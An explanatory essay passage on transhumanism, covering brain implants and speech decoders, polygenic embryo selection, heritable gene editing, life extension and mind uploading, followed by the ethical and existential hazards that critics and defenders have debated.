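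The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is an argument about the future, not a measurement of something already under way. It assumes that AI will become a cheaper substitute for people at nearly everything. The argument also has to explain why people wouldn't use their remaining power to stop the process. They would still own the companies and have the vote, and AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. People who do little paid work can still have political influence, as pensioners do.

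Kulveit and colleagues can answer that ownership and voting rights depend on institutions that currently need people's cooperation. Pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom have parents drawing pensions and expect to draw one themselves. States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because they need less tax from their citizens, and many of them are undemocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If the comparison holds for AI, the outcome depends heavily on how strong a country's institutions are before its government stops needing its citizens' work.

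## What does transhumanism propose, and how much of it exists?

Transhumanists hope to connect brains to computers, choose and edit their children's genes, slow or reverse ageing, and eventually run human minds on computers. Some of this work has begun, but so far doctors have mostly used it to treat people who are ill or disabled, which many people who reject transhumanism would also support.

Whether a technology counts as human enhancement depends on what its user can do without it. A hearing aid restores a function by bringing someone closer to normal hearing, whereas a device that let a healthy person hear ultrasound would be an enhancement. The same drug can serve either purpose. Stimulants help people with attention deficit disorder to concentrate, and some students without the disorder take them before exams. Vaccines are hard to classify because they give healthy people a resistance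 they would otherwise lack, yet hardly anyone thinks of a measles vaccine as transhumanist.

### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. The new implants mostly read. When someone with a spinal injury tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, still fire in a pattern, even though the signal never reaches the muscles. Electrodes record the pattern, and software trained on the person's earlier attempts uses it to move a cursor.

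Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew fine threads of electrodes into his motor cortex. Before the implant, he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. Some of the threads pulled out of his brain within weeks, and he lost control of the cursor until engineers changed the software. The implant sends signals out to a computer and puts no knowledge or thoughts into his brain, so Vance overstates it when he calls Arbaugh the closest thing we have to a cyborg, with AI "fused right into his brain".

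| Device | Where it sits | People who have had it | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Threads inside the motor cortex | More than 30 | Cleared for a large US trial |
| Synchron Stentrode | A blood vessel beside the motor cortex | 10 with the first version, some with the second | Trials of the second version paused |
| Neuracle NEO | On the membrane that covers the brain | 36 in trials, plus buyers since July | On sale in China |
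| Paradromics Connexus | Electrodes inside the speech area | At least 1 | Early trial |
| Merge Labs | Undecided; plans to use ultrasound | None reported | Research |

Neuralink's new trial is "pivotal", the kind American regulators require before they consider letting a company sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant. Musk forecast in 2024 that a thousand people would have the implant by 2026. He also promises sight for the blind and, within a few years, walking for the paralysed. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that nobody has yet received the company's vision implant or walked again because of Neuralink.

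Synchron's brain implant, the Stentrode, can be put in without opening the skull. It is a mesh tube, much like the stents that hold arteries open, and doctors feed it up through the jugular vein. Volunteers with the first version have sent emails, shopped online and controlled an Apple headset. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that the company paused trials of the Stentrode's wireless successor because of a fault in the cable that carries signals away from the implant. Synchron said the pause was its own decision and that it had found no safety problem.

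China approved NEO for sale in March 2026. When the wearer thinks about grasping something, electrodes on the brain's outer membrane detect the activity, and a robotic glove closes the hand. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) describes the first commercial operation, in July, on a patient in Shanghai who had been unable to grasp since a car accident ten years earlier. *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S*, by the American competitor Paradromics, argues that NEO is less advanced than implants that record individual neurons. That is probably true of the signal, but patients may care more that NEO is on sale. It costs an estimated 41,000 to 69,000 dollars, including surgery. The same article counts more than 50 Chinese trials of brain–computer interfaces completed by mid-2025, the year the government made the technology a national priority.

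Merge Labs is the most openly transhumanist of these companies. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes its mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", with no mention of patients. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a co-founder in a personal capacity. The company raised 252 million dollars, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. When it launched in January, it had a plan but no product.

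### Speech, and the AI that decodes it

The most impressive results so far come from a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. It had left him paralysed and very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used a brain implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He produced nearly two million words, averaging 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job.

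When he tries to speak, 256 electrodes record the activity in the part of his brain that would move his mouth. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then works out the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. When researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the latest version got more than 99% of the words right. His own conversations were harder for the system, which got 53% of those sentences exactly right the first time. He corrected another 13% himself.

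Narrow AI is enough for this. The decoder only has to turn one person's brain activity into words, and being able to do unrelated tasks wouldn't make it better at that. Neuralink's cursor software is similarly specialised. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes how the company trains it on participants' past recordings so that it doesn't have to learn their signals from scratch for every task. Neuralink has also connected a speech implant to Grok, a general-purpose model made by Musk's company xAI. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a man in the speech trial can think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running Grok carries it out on his computer. But the implant would work without the agent, which could also take the same instruction from a keyboard.

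Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, so even the best speech implant restores only part of the speech its user lost. Paradromics (2026) says its technology is designed to "restore and enhance human capabilities", but the first person to use its implant is a woman whose motor neuron disease makes her speech difficult to understand. She used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone.

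Cursor control is nearer to the line between restoring and enhancing. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a running summary of the company's own figures, reports that an able-bodied person using a mouse scores 8 to 10 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. A participant named Nick passed 10 in his first week. His result could be called enhanced pointing, though he also used a robotic arm to feed himself. A healthy person would need brain surgery to point slightly better than with a mouse.

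### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and usually transfer one embryo at a time to the womb. Clinics have been able to check embryos for single-gene diseases since around 1990. In polygenic selection, a laboratory adds up the tiny effects of thousands of DNA variants to score each embryo for a trait such as height or the risk of diabetes, and the parents choose the embryo with the best score. The first child known to have come from this kind of screening was born in 2020. Several American companies now sell it, and some offer to predict intelligence.

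A short formula gives the average gain over picking an embryo at random:

Expected gain = E[max of n] × r × σ/√2

- E[max of n] is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For five draws it is about 1.16.
- r is the correlation between the score and the trait, so r² is the share of the variation that the score explains.
- σ is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ.
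- Dividing by √2 allows for the fact that embryos from the same parents have only about half the genetic variance of the whole population.

With five embryos and an r² of 0.05, the gain is 1.16 × 0.224 × 10.6, or about 2.8 IQ points. In 2018, Savage and colleagues reported a score with about that r², and Lee and colleagues reported one with an r² of 0.07 to 0.10, which would raise the gain to between 3.3 and 3.9 points. Herasight, a company that sells embryo scores, has since claimed a considerably stronger score. An r² of 0.16 would give a gain of 4.9 points. Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. With an r² of 0.05, ten embryos would give 3.6 points and a hundred would give 5.9.

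Real gains may well be smaller, because scores predict differences within a family less well than differences across a population. Parents who pass on high-scoring genes also tend to provide more books and better schools, so part of a score's predictive power comes from upbringing. That part doesn't help in choosing between embryos that would grow up in the same home. Selzam and colleagues (2019) compared twins and found that scores predicted intelligence and school achievement about 60% more strongly between families than within them. A difference of that size would reduce the 2.8-point gain to about 1.7. The best-scoring embryo may also fail to implant, older patients often have fewer than five embryos to choose from, and most scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry.

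Parents would struggle to notice even the full 2.8 points. Siblings' IQs differ by about 12 points on average, so the child from the chosen embryo would outscore a sibling from a randomly chosen one only about 57% of the time. Genes predict height better than they predict IQ, but when Karavani and colleagues (2019) checked 28 large families with grown children, selecting for the highest genetic height score would have picked the tallest child in only about a quarter of them. Nobody can yet do the same check on the IQs of children whose parents used the service, because the oldest are still very young.

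Bigger gains would need a different technique. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed making eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryo, creating new embryos from those, and repeating the process. This could fit many generations of selection into a few years. Scientists have made working eggs from stem cells in mice but not in people, and the genetic scores used to choose embryos might become inaccurate for embryos so unlike anyone alive.

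### Editing heritable genes

Selection can only choose among the combinations of genes that the parents produce, whereas editing could add a variant that neither parent has. The usual tool, CRISPR, uses a short strand of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it deletes or changes some of the DNA's letters.

If doctors edit an adult's blood cells, the patient's children do not inherit the change. Britain approved a treatment of this kind for sickle-cell disease in 2023. An edit to an embryo can reach every cell in the body, including the eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations.

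In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which makes a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls were not ill, and he wanted to give them a resistance that most healthy people lack, so this was arguably the first attempt at heritable human enhancement. The edits in the twins did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and nobody has shown that the girls are resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

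Several American start-ups have since set out to make embryo editing reliable, starting with inherited diseases. Intelligence would be a far harder target because thousands of variants each affect it very slightly, and researchers often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants has the effect. They can still use a genetic score to predict a trait without knowing this, but to edit the trait they would need to know which DNA letter to change.

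### Living longer

Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at the age of 122, and nobody is known to have lived longer. Average life expectancy has risen a great deal since Calment's birth, mainly because fewer people die young, but the record has stood for almost 30 years.

Among adults, the yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. A drug that halved the risk at every age would therefore give each person the risk of someone eight years younger and add only about eight years of life. No existing medicine comes close to halving the risk. For people to live to 150, a treatment would have to slow the doubling or repeatedly undo the damage that causes it.

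Some drugs extend life in animals. In 2009 Harrison and colleagues gave rapamycin, which suppresses the immune system, to mice that were about as old as a person of 60. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% for females and 9% for males. Trials in people have been short and measured things like body fat and muscle instead of lifespan. Testing whether a drug extends human life would take decades, and researchers don't yet have a blood test or other quick measure they trust as a substitute.

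Other researchers want to make old cells behave like young ones. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory turned adult mouse cells back into stem cells by switching on four genes. Switching on some of these genes for a shorter time may rejuvenate a cell without erasing its identity as, say, a nerve cell. In January 2026 American regulators cleared the company Life Biosciences to try three of the genes in people with damaged optic nerves. The trial is meant to restore sight, though the investors' larger hope is to reverse ageing.

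Life extension is hard to classify as either medicine or enhancement. A doctor who prevents a heart attack at 70 is practising ordinary medicine. But growing frail with age is normal for healthy people, so a drug that stopped it would count as an enhancement, even if it worked by preventing heart attacks, cancer and dementia one after another. Some transhumanists don't expect the science to arrive in time for them. Max More, who gave transhumanism its modern definition, later ran Alcor. The organisation stores dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them, though nobody knows how to do that.

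### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, means running a computer model of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The usual proposal is to preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron and connection from slice to slice. Programmers would then model how each neuron responds to its inputs and run all the models together.

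Scientists have got as far as mapping the brain of a fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A later map of a male, which also covers the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, has about 166,000 neurons. Narrow AI did most of the tracing for the FlyWire map, and people spent roughly 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

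Shiu and colleagues turned the female's map into a simulation in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the signal spread through the network to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly. The model is not yet an emulation of a fly, because it leaves out hormones and learning and treats all neurons as working in much the same way.

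Other groups have simulated far more neurons. In 2025 researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run a model of a mouse's cortex with about 9 million neurons. They built it from general data about the types of cell and how they tend to connect, so it doesn't copy the brain of any particular mouse. A person who hoped to survive as an upload would need a copy of their own brain.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Shapson-Coe and colleagues' 2024 images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex take up 1.4 petabytes. At the same resolution, a whole brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need roughly 1.7 million petabytes. Better microscopes and cheaper storage could solve that problem, but a complete map may still not be enough. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, and they still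 can't reproduce everything the worm does. This is partly because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how chemicals in the brain change it from moment to moment.

### What transhumanists disagree about

People who share these hopes can disagree about nearly everything else. Extropianism, the movement More helped start around 1990, was strongly libertarian. Its members thought adults should be free to alter their own bodies, and trusted markets more than governments to develop the technology and lower its price.

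Technoprogressives want governments to do much more. The sociologist James Hughes, who helped to run the World Transhumanist Association, made their case in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He argued that the state should test enhancements for safety and make them available to everyone through public health care, because a free market would sell them to the rich first. Libertarians answer that early buyers of mobile phones also paid high prices, and that their money helped to make phones cheap. The comparison is weaker for embryo selection, because a child who has already been born can't benefit from it when the price falls.

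Singularitarians care most about the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which they expect to change the world so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known of them, forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that this would happen in 2045, with people merging with their machines. This strand of transhumanism depends most on AGI. Libertarians and technoprogressives can argue about who should pay for a child to gain 2.8 IQ points, but the argument hardly matters to singularitarians, because the child would be at most a young adult when machines overtook everyone.

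## What are the hazards of altering human beings?

A brain operation with a small risk of serious injury can make sense for someone who can't move or speak but not for a healthy person who wants to type faster, because the patient has far more to gain. So even good results in patients don't show that a procedure is safe enough to use as an enhancement.

### Surgery and gene editing

Experimental brain implants have a fairly good record so far. Rubin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 people with paralysis who had lived with BrainGate, an American research implant, for a combined 12,203 days. The device caused 68 recorded problems, six of them serious. The most common was irritated skin around the socket on the head. Nobody died because of the implant or developed an infection inside the skull. But 14 people are too few to reveal rare but severe harms. Even if one operation in ten killed the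 patient, there would be a 23% chance of seeing no deaths among 14.

In 2014 Phil Kennedy, a neurologist who had pioneered brain implants for paralysed patients, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his own healthy brain so that he could study speech. His brain swelled, and for a while he could barely speak. He recovered, but the wound didn't heal properly and surgeons later had to remove the electronics.

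Changing genes has also injured patients. In trials that began around 2000 in Paris and London, doctors used a virus to carry a working gene into the blood stem cells of 20 boys with a deadly immune disorder. Most of the boys gained a working immune system. But in five, the virus put the gene near others that control cell growth, and they developed leukaemia, which killed one. Parents might reasonably accept that risk for a child who would otherwise die, but not to raise a healthy child's IQ by a few points.

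Embryos are harder still to edit safely. Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) used CRISPR on human embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. The cells failed to repair about half of the cuts, and then lost part or all of the chromosome. Newer tools that change a single DNA letter without cutting both strands should make this rarer. But an embryo can't consent, and any mistake can pass to its descendants. The health-law scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) pointed out in *Protecting the Endangered Human* that genes seldom have only one function. They considered the danger to the child reason enough for an international ban.

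Ordinary conception also carries risks, since about 3% of babies have a serious birth defect. If editing ever became safer than that, the safety argument against it would be much weaker. For now, most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by choosing an unaffected embryo, so they have little reason to accept the extra risk of editing one.

### Implants that outlive their makers

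Second Sight's Argus II implant gave more than 350 blind people a crude form of vision. The company nearly ran out of money in 2020 and stopped supporting the implant. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that users whose equipment broke could no longer get repairs and had to hunt for spare parts.

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she came to think of it as part of herself. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it taken out, although it still worked and she and her husband had tried to buy it. An enhanced person could become even more dependent on a company, for example if an implant stored memories. Regulators could deal with much of this hazard by making companies set aside money for repairs and removals before they sell any implants.

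### Access to the brain

An implant that decodes attempted speech may also pick up words that its user meant to keep private. In 2025 Kunz and colleagues tested this with four people who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. When the participants imagined saying sentences, the decoder was up to 74% accurate. When they silently counted shapes on a screen, it could pick up some of the numbers, even though nobody had asked them to say anything to themselves. As a safeguard, the researchers made the decoder ignore inner speech until the user thought of an unusual phrase, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

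The decoder had to learn each person's signals with that person's help, so it is far from being able to read any thought at will. A more immediate problem is what companies do with recordings they already have. The Neurorights Foundation, an American campaign group, examined 30 companies that sell brain-reading devices to consumers. It reported in 2024 that 29 appeared to have access to customers' brain data with no meaningful limits. Chile's Supreme Court had already ordered one company, Emotiv, to delete a former senator's data.

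Devices that send signals into the brain can change what a person wants. Dutch doctors described a man in his sixties whose severe Parkinson's disease improved when they stimulated a region deep in his brain. The stimulation also made him manic, and no setting relieved the Parkinson's without causing mania. With the device off, he was bedridden but could think clearly, and in that state he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors could turn the device off to ask him, but if an enhancement permanently changed someone's values, nobody could ask the person as they were before the change.

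No criminal is publicly known to have taken over a brain implant. But Marin and colleagues showed in 2018 that such an attack is plausible, by working out how one commercial brain stimulator communicated and sending it unauthorised commands.

### Would the upload be you?

Whole brain emulation could kill the people who undergo it without anyone noticing. The scan would destroy the brain, and a computer would then run a mind with the dead person's memories. That mind would say it had survived whether or not it was the same person, so its testimony couldn't show whether the person had survived.

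Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, examined the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an imaginary machine. It records every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect replica. Many people would call this a fast way to travel. Parfit then imagined a newer machine that leaves the original traveller alive on Earth, but with a damaged heart that will kill him in a few days. He can talk to his replica on Mars, but most people in his position would still feel that they were about to die.

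Copies also cause a logical problem. Suppose a company makes two uploads of Anna. If both are Anna, then they are the same person, which is false, because they can have different thoughts and one can be switched off while the other runs. If an upload is Anna only when nobody makes another, then whether she survives depends on what happens on a different computer.

Parfit concluded that what matters is that someone in the future has the right psychological connections to you, such as your memories, intentions and character, even if that person isn't you. He thought a replica could provide this about as well as ordinary survival does. Susan Schneider was more cautious in *Artificial You* (2019). She argued that "patternism", her name for the view that a person is a pattern of information, can't be right as it stands, because a pattern, unlike a person, can exist in many places at once. On her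 view, someone who uploads would probably die and leave a copy.

Gradual replacement seems less alarming. Suppose surgeons swap 1% of a patient's brain for artificial parts every month, while the patient goes to work as usual. The patient doesn't obviously die in any month, which is why David Chalmers, another philosopher, thinks this is the safest way to upload. Schneider isn't reassured, since going slowly may only hide the moment at which it goes wrong. There is also no sharp limit below which a change is too small to raise the puzzle. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, accept that a radical enough enhancement might turn someone into a different person, but they point out that children change enormously as they grow up and nobody thinks that is bad for them.

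Whether the upload is conscious at all is a separate question, and Searle would say that running the program isn't enough to make it so. The two questions have different implications for existential risk. If everyone uploaded and the uploads were conscious but were new people, billions would have died, but a civilisation of minds with human memories would carry on. If the uploads felt nothing, humanity would be extinct, though the uploading might look successful from outside.

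### Pressure to keep up

In 2004, the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers to name the idea most dangerous to humanity. One of them, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, asked in his answer, *Transhumanism* (2004), "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?"

Some advantages are positional, meaning they are worth having only if other people lack them. Suppose two families want the last place at a school, and each values it at 10. If their children are equally able, each family has an even chance of getting the place, which is worth 5. The price and medical risk of an enhancement together amount to a loss of 3, and an enhanced child always beats an unenhanced one.

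| | Family B doesn't enhance | Family B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Family A doesn't enhance | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| Family A enhances | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Family A does better by enhancing whatever family B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B doesn't enhance, and 2 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so both enhance and end up with 2, although they would have had 5 if neither had enhanced. Professional cyclists were in a similar position with drugs. After Lance Armstrong lost his seven Tour de France titles for doping, cycling's governing body didn't award them to anyone else, because so many of his rivals were also under suspicion.

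The result changes if the enhancement is good in itself. Suppose it also gives a child pleasures and abilities worth 4, whatever other children have. If both families enhance, each now gets 6, which is better than 5. Height is close to the first case. Literacy is closer to the second, because reading is still worthwhile when everyone can do it.

People disagree about which case intelligence resembles. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, asked what the status of Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. Bostrom and Ord reply that diseases need cures and scientific questions need answers, however the credit is shared. They seem right about the benefits of research, though a parent choosing an embryo may mainly want an advantage in university admissions.

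When an advantage is valuable only because others lack it, a ban would leave both families better off. But governments can face the same incentives as the families. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, an advocate of enhancement, argued that a treaty would fail because every country would gain by breaking it and attracting customers.

### Unequal access

Rich children already tend to get better schools and health care, and enhancement could add a biological advantage. Biologist Lee Silver predicted that humanity would eventually divide into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". Annas and colleagues thought equal access to enhancement was "pie in the sky" when fewer than 10% of the world's people had modern medical care.

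Embryo selection alone would create such a division very slowly. Choosing among five embryos would add about 2.8 IQ points per generation, by the estimate given earlier, so a group would need more than five generations, or about 160 years, to gain 15 points. Even that estimate assumes that the gains add up fully and that members have children only with one another. Making eggs and sperm from stem cells could make the process much faster.

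An unfair advantage isn't an existential risk in itself, because later generations can tax it, share it or catch up. It could become one if enhanced people used it to build a permanent worldwide tyranny.

### Eugenics and disability

The British scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for efforts to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Governments later pursued it by force. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck. Officials had labelled Buck, her mother and her baby daughter feeble-minded, but the daughter later made her school's honour roll. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and later murdered at least 200,000 disabled or mentally ill people.

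Transhumanism is directly connected to this history. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, although he had attacked Nazi racial theories in the 1930s. Critics have also linked AGI research to eugenics.

Present-day transhumanists answer that the great wrong of eugenics was coercion, and that they want parents, not the state, to choose. This difference is important, but it doesn't remove all pressure on parents. Annas and colleagues expected a new eugenics to come from parents competing to have better children. Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher who supports enhancement, argued in 2001 that parents have a moral duty to select the child likely to have the best life. He didn't want the law to enforce this duty, but parents who ignored it might still face blame.

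Disability scholars add that the eugenicists were wrong about disability itself as well as about methods, because much of what makes a disability bad comes from other people's decisions. A wheelchair user can't get into a building, for example, because someone put in steps and no ramp. Adrienne Asch, a blind American bioethicist, argued that parents who select against a disability judge the whole child by one trait. They learn that an embryo will be deaf and don't ask what else the child might be. If fewer disabled children are born, those who are may also get less support and patience.

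Defenders of selection reply that a woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida doesn't insult people who have it. Asch could answer that folic acid protects a particular child, while selection replaces one possible child with another. Her objection is weak for Tay–Sachs disease, which usually kills children by about age five however well society treats them. It is much stronger for deafness, since many deaf people see themselves as part of a community with its own language and don't want a cure.

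### Do equal rights depend on a shared nature?

Fukuyama worried most about the threat to political equality. He wrote that Americans fought for two centuries over who counted as fully human, and slowly accepted that being human is enough to entitle a person to equal rights. This belief depends on a human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. If transhumanists alter that essence, the enhanced may claim greater rights than the people they leave behind.

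Bostrom replied the same year in *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*. He doubted three assumptions he found in the argument: that a single human essence exists, that only beings with it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it. Human genes have always been changing, and societies have repeatedly extended rights to excluded people without first discovering an essence in them.

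Bostrom developed the point in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). "Dignity" can mean the basic respect owed to every person or a quality of excellence that people have to different degrees. Bostrom argued that posthumans could have both without taking any dignity away from ordinary people. In his view, dignity depends on what someone is and could become, not on whether they were engineered.

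This is a good answer to the question of what rights people ought to have. A brilliant physicist has no more right to a fair trial than anyone else, and neither would a physicist with an implant. The argument is a weaker answer to Fukuyama's practical fear that enhanced people would take more rights because they had the power to.

The Catholic Church also objects on grounds of dignity. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, discusses transhumanism separately from AI, in paragraphs 115–122. An earlier Vatican document, *Dignitas Personae* (2008), set out the Church's case in detail. It accepted gene therapy on a patient's own body cells but rejected genetic enhancement, on the grounds that people who try to create a new type of human being are taking the place of their Creator. It also warned of stigma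 against people who lack the favoured traits. Unlike the first argument, this warning doesn't depend on belief in a Creator, and it is close to Asch's argument.

### The reversal test

Fukuyama also argued that good and bad traits are connected. If people were never violent they couldn't defend themselves, he wrote, and if they never felt jealousy they would never feel love. In his view, improving one trait would therefore affect others unpredictably.

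Bostrom and Ord suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with the reliable service chose to keep it, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58% preferred their unreliable service and 6% chose the more reliable one.

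The reversal test is meant to expose this bias. Someone who thinks that raising a quantity would be bad is asked whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. This would be a remarkable coincidence for most quantities, so they should explain why it is true. For example, few people who oppose raising human intelligence would like to see it fall.

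Evolution has probably got the size of the human heart about right for the human body, but Bostrom and Ord don't think the same is true of intelligence. A bigger brain once meant a greater risk of starvation and of death in childbirth, but food is now plentiful in many countries and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. *The Wisdom of Nature*, which Bostrom wrote with Anders Sandberg, uses the same approach to sort proposed enhancements. It accepts that evolved traits are often hard to improve, and looks for cases in which evolution selected for something other than what we want or couldn't produce what an engineer can. This meets Fukuyama's point about linked traits better than a general answer would, because it shows why some enhancements look foolish and others promising.

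Another explanation is that change itself is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord answer with a second thought experiment, the double reversal test. A poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists offer a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the therapy with no poison in the water, so it is hard to see why that would have been wrong.

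The test is persuasive against someone who says that more intelligence would simply be bad, but it has limits, some of which Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. It assumes that the enhancement is safe and affordable, and it covers only consequences, not whether an act breaks a moral rule. It is also less conclusive about very large changes, because it is less of a coincidence if the best level lies somewhere within a wide range. It therefore supports a gain of a few IQ points much better than it supports becoming posthuman. The philosopher G. A. Cohen would have added that people can reasonably cherish a valuable thing that exists and refuse to swap it for something slightly better, as a parent can refuse to exchange a child without believing that the child is the best possible one.

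### Could humanity split and fight?

Annas and colleagues described a much greater danger than Fukuyama did. They argued that if genetic engineers created a new species, its members would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary humans might expect this and attack first. Annas and colleagues therefore called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

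The draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would require countries to make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically modified embryo. No country could sign up to only part of the treaty. Anyone who wanted to start such a pregnancy would first have to get the law changed, which would put the burden of proof on them. Its drafters accepted that cloning might be justified if a catastrophe left everyone sterile, but they did not foresee such a need.

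Bostrom replied that people would differ by degrees. Some would have one enhancement and others several, and the least enhanced would overlap with the most talented of the unenhanced, so there might be no clear line between two sides. He pointed out that the tallest 90% of people could already gang up on the shortest 10% but don't.

Height is a mild example, though, because tall and short people marry each other and grow up in the same families. A hereditary group that lived apart and had its own schools would be more like a racial caste, and racial castes have a much worse history. People also don't need a difference in species as an excuse for genocide, since every genocide in history has been committed by humans against other humans. A war between enhanced and ordinary people could be existential if it killed everyone or left one side permanently enslaved. But it would require a large,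 separate and hostile group of enhanced people, and present technology is nowhere near producing one.

### Cleverer people, worse weapons

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu support enhancement, but in 2008 they warned that making people cleverer could be dangerous unless it also made them more moral. They argued that faster science would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people, and that in a large enough population a few would want to use them. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) restates the argument and uses the term "Ultimate Harm" for an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, which would be an existential catastrophe.

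Suppose that a million people could each cause such a disaster, and that each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing to. The chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If moral enhancement made each person ten times less likely to choose it, the overall chance would still be almost 10%.

The argument rests partly on the claim that it is easier to do great harm than great good. John Harris, a British bioethicist, called this absurd. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped stop a man from blowing up an airliner with 290 people on board in 2009. Persson and Savulescu answer that chances to save so many people are rare, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. They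 seem right about single acts, but the balance of harm and good also depends on how many people work towards each, and many more people work on vaccines than on plagues.

Persson and Savulescu wanted to develop drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of fairness. In 2008 they thought such treatment was possible only to a very small extent, but that it should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective. A voluntary programme would do little good because would-be mass murderers are unlikely to volunteer.

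Harris objected that there is no virtue in doing what you can't avoid doing. Persson and Savulescu replied that a thoroughly decent person already finds some acts unthinkable and is no less free as a result. Robert Sparrow's objection in *Better Living Through Chemistry* is harder to answer. Whoever designs the treatment has power over everyone who receives it, and people can be unfree under such power even if nobody uses it against them. Sparrow thinks that any technology for shaping behaviour is much more likely to be used for ill than for good. A dictator would be at least as interested in a drug that made people obedient as a philosopher would be in one that made them fair. If a population could no longer rebel, that might itself be an existential catastrophe.

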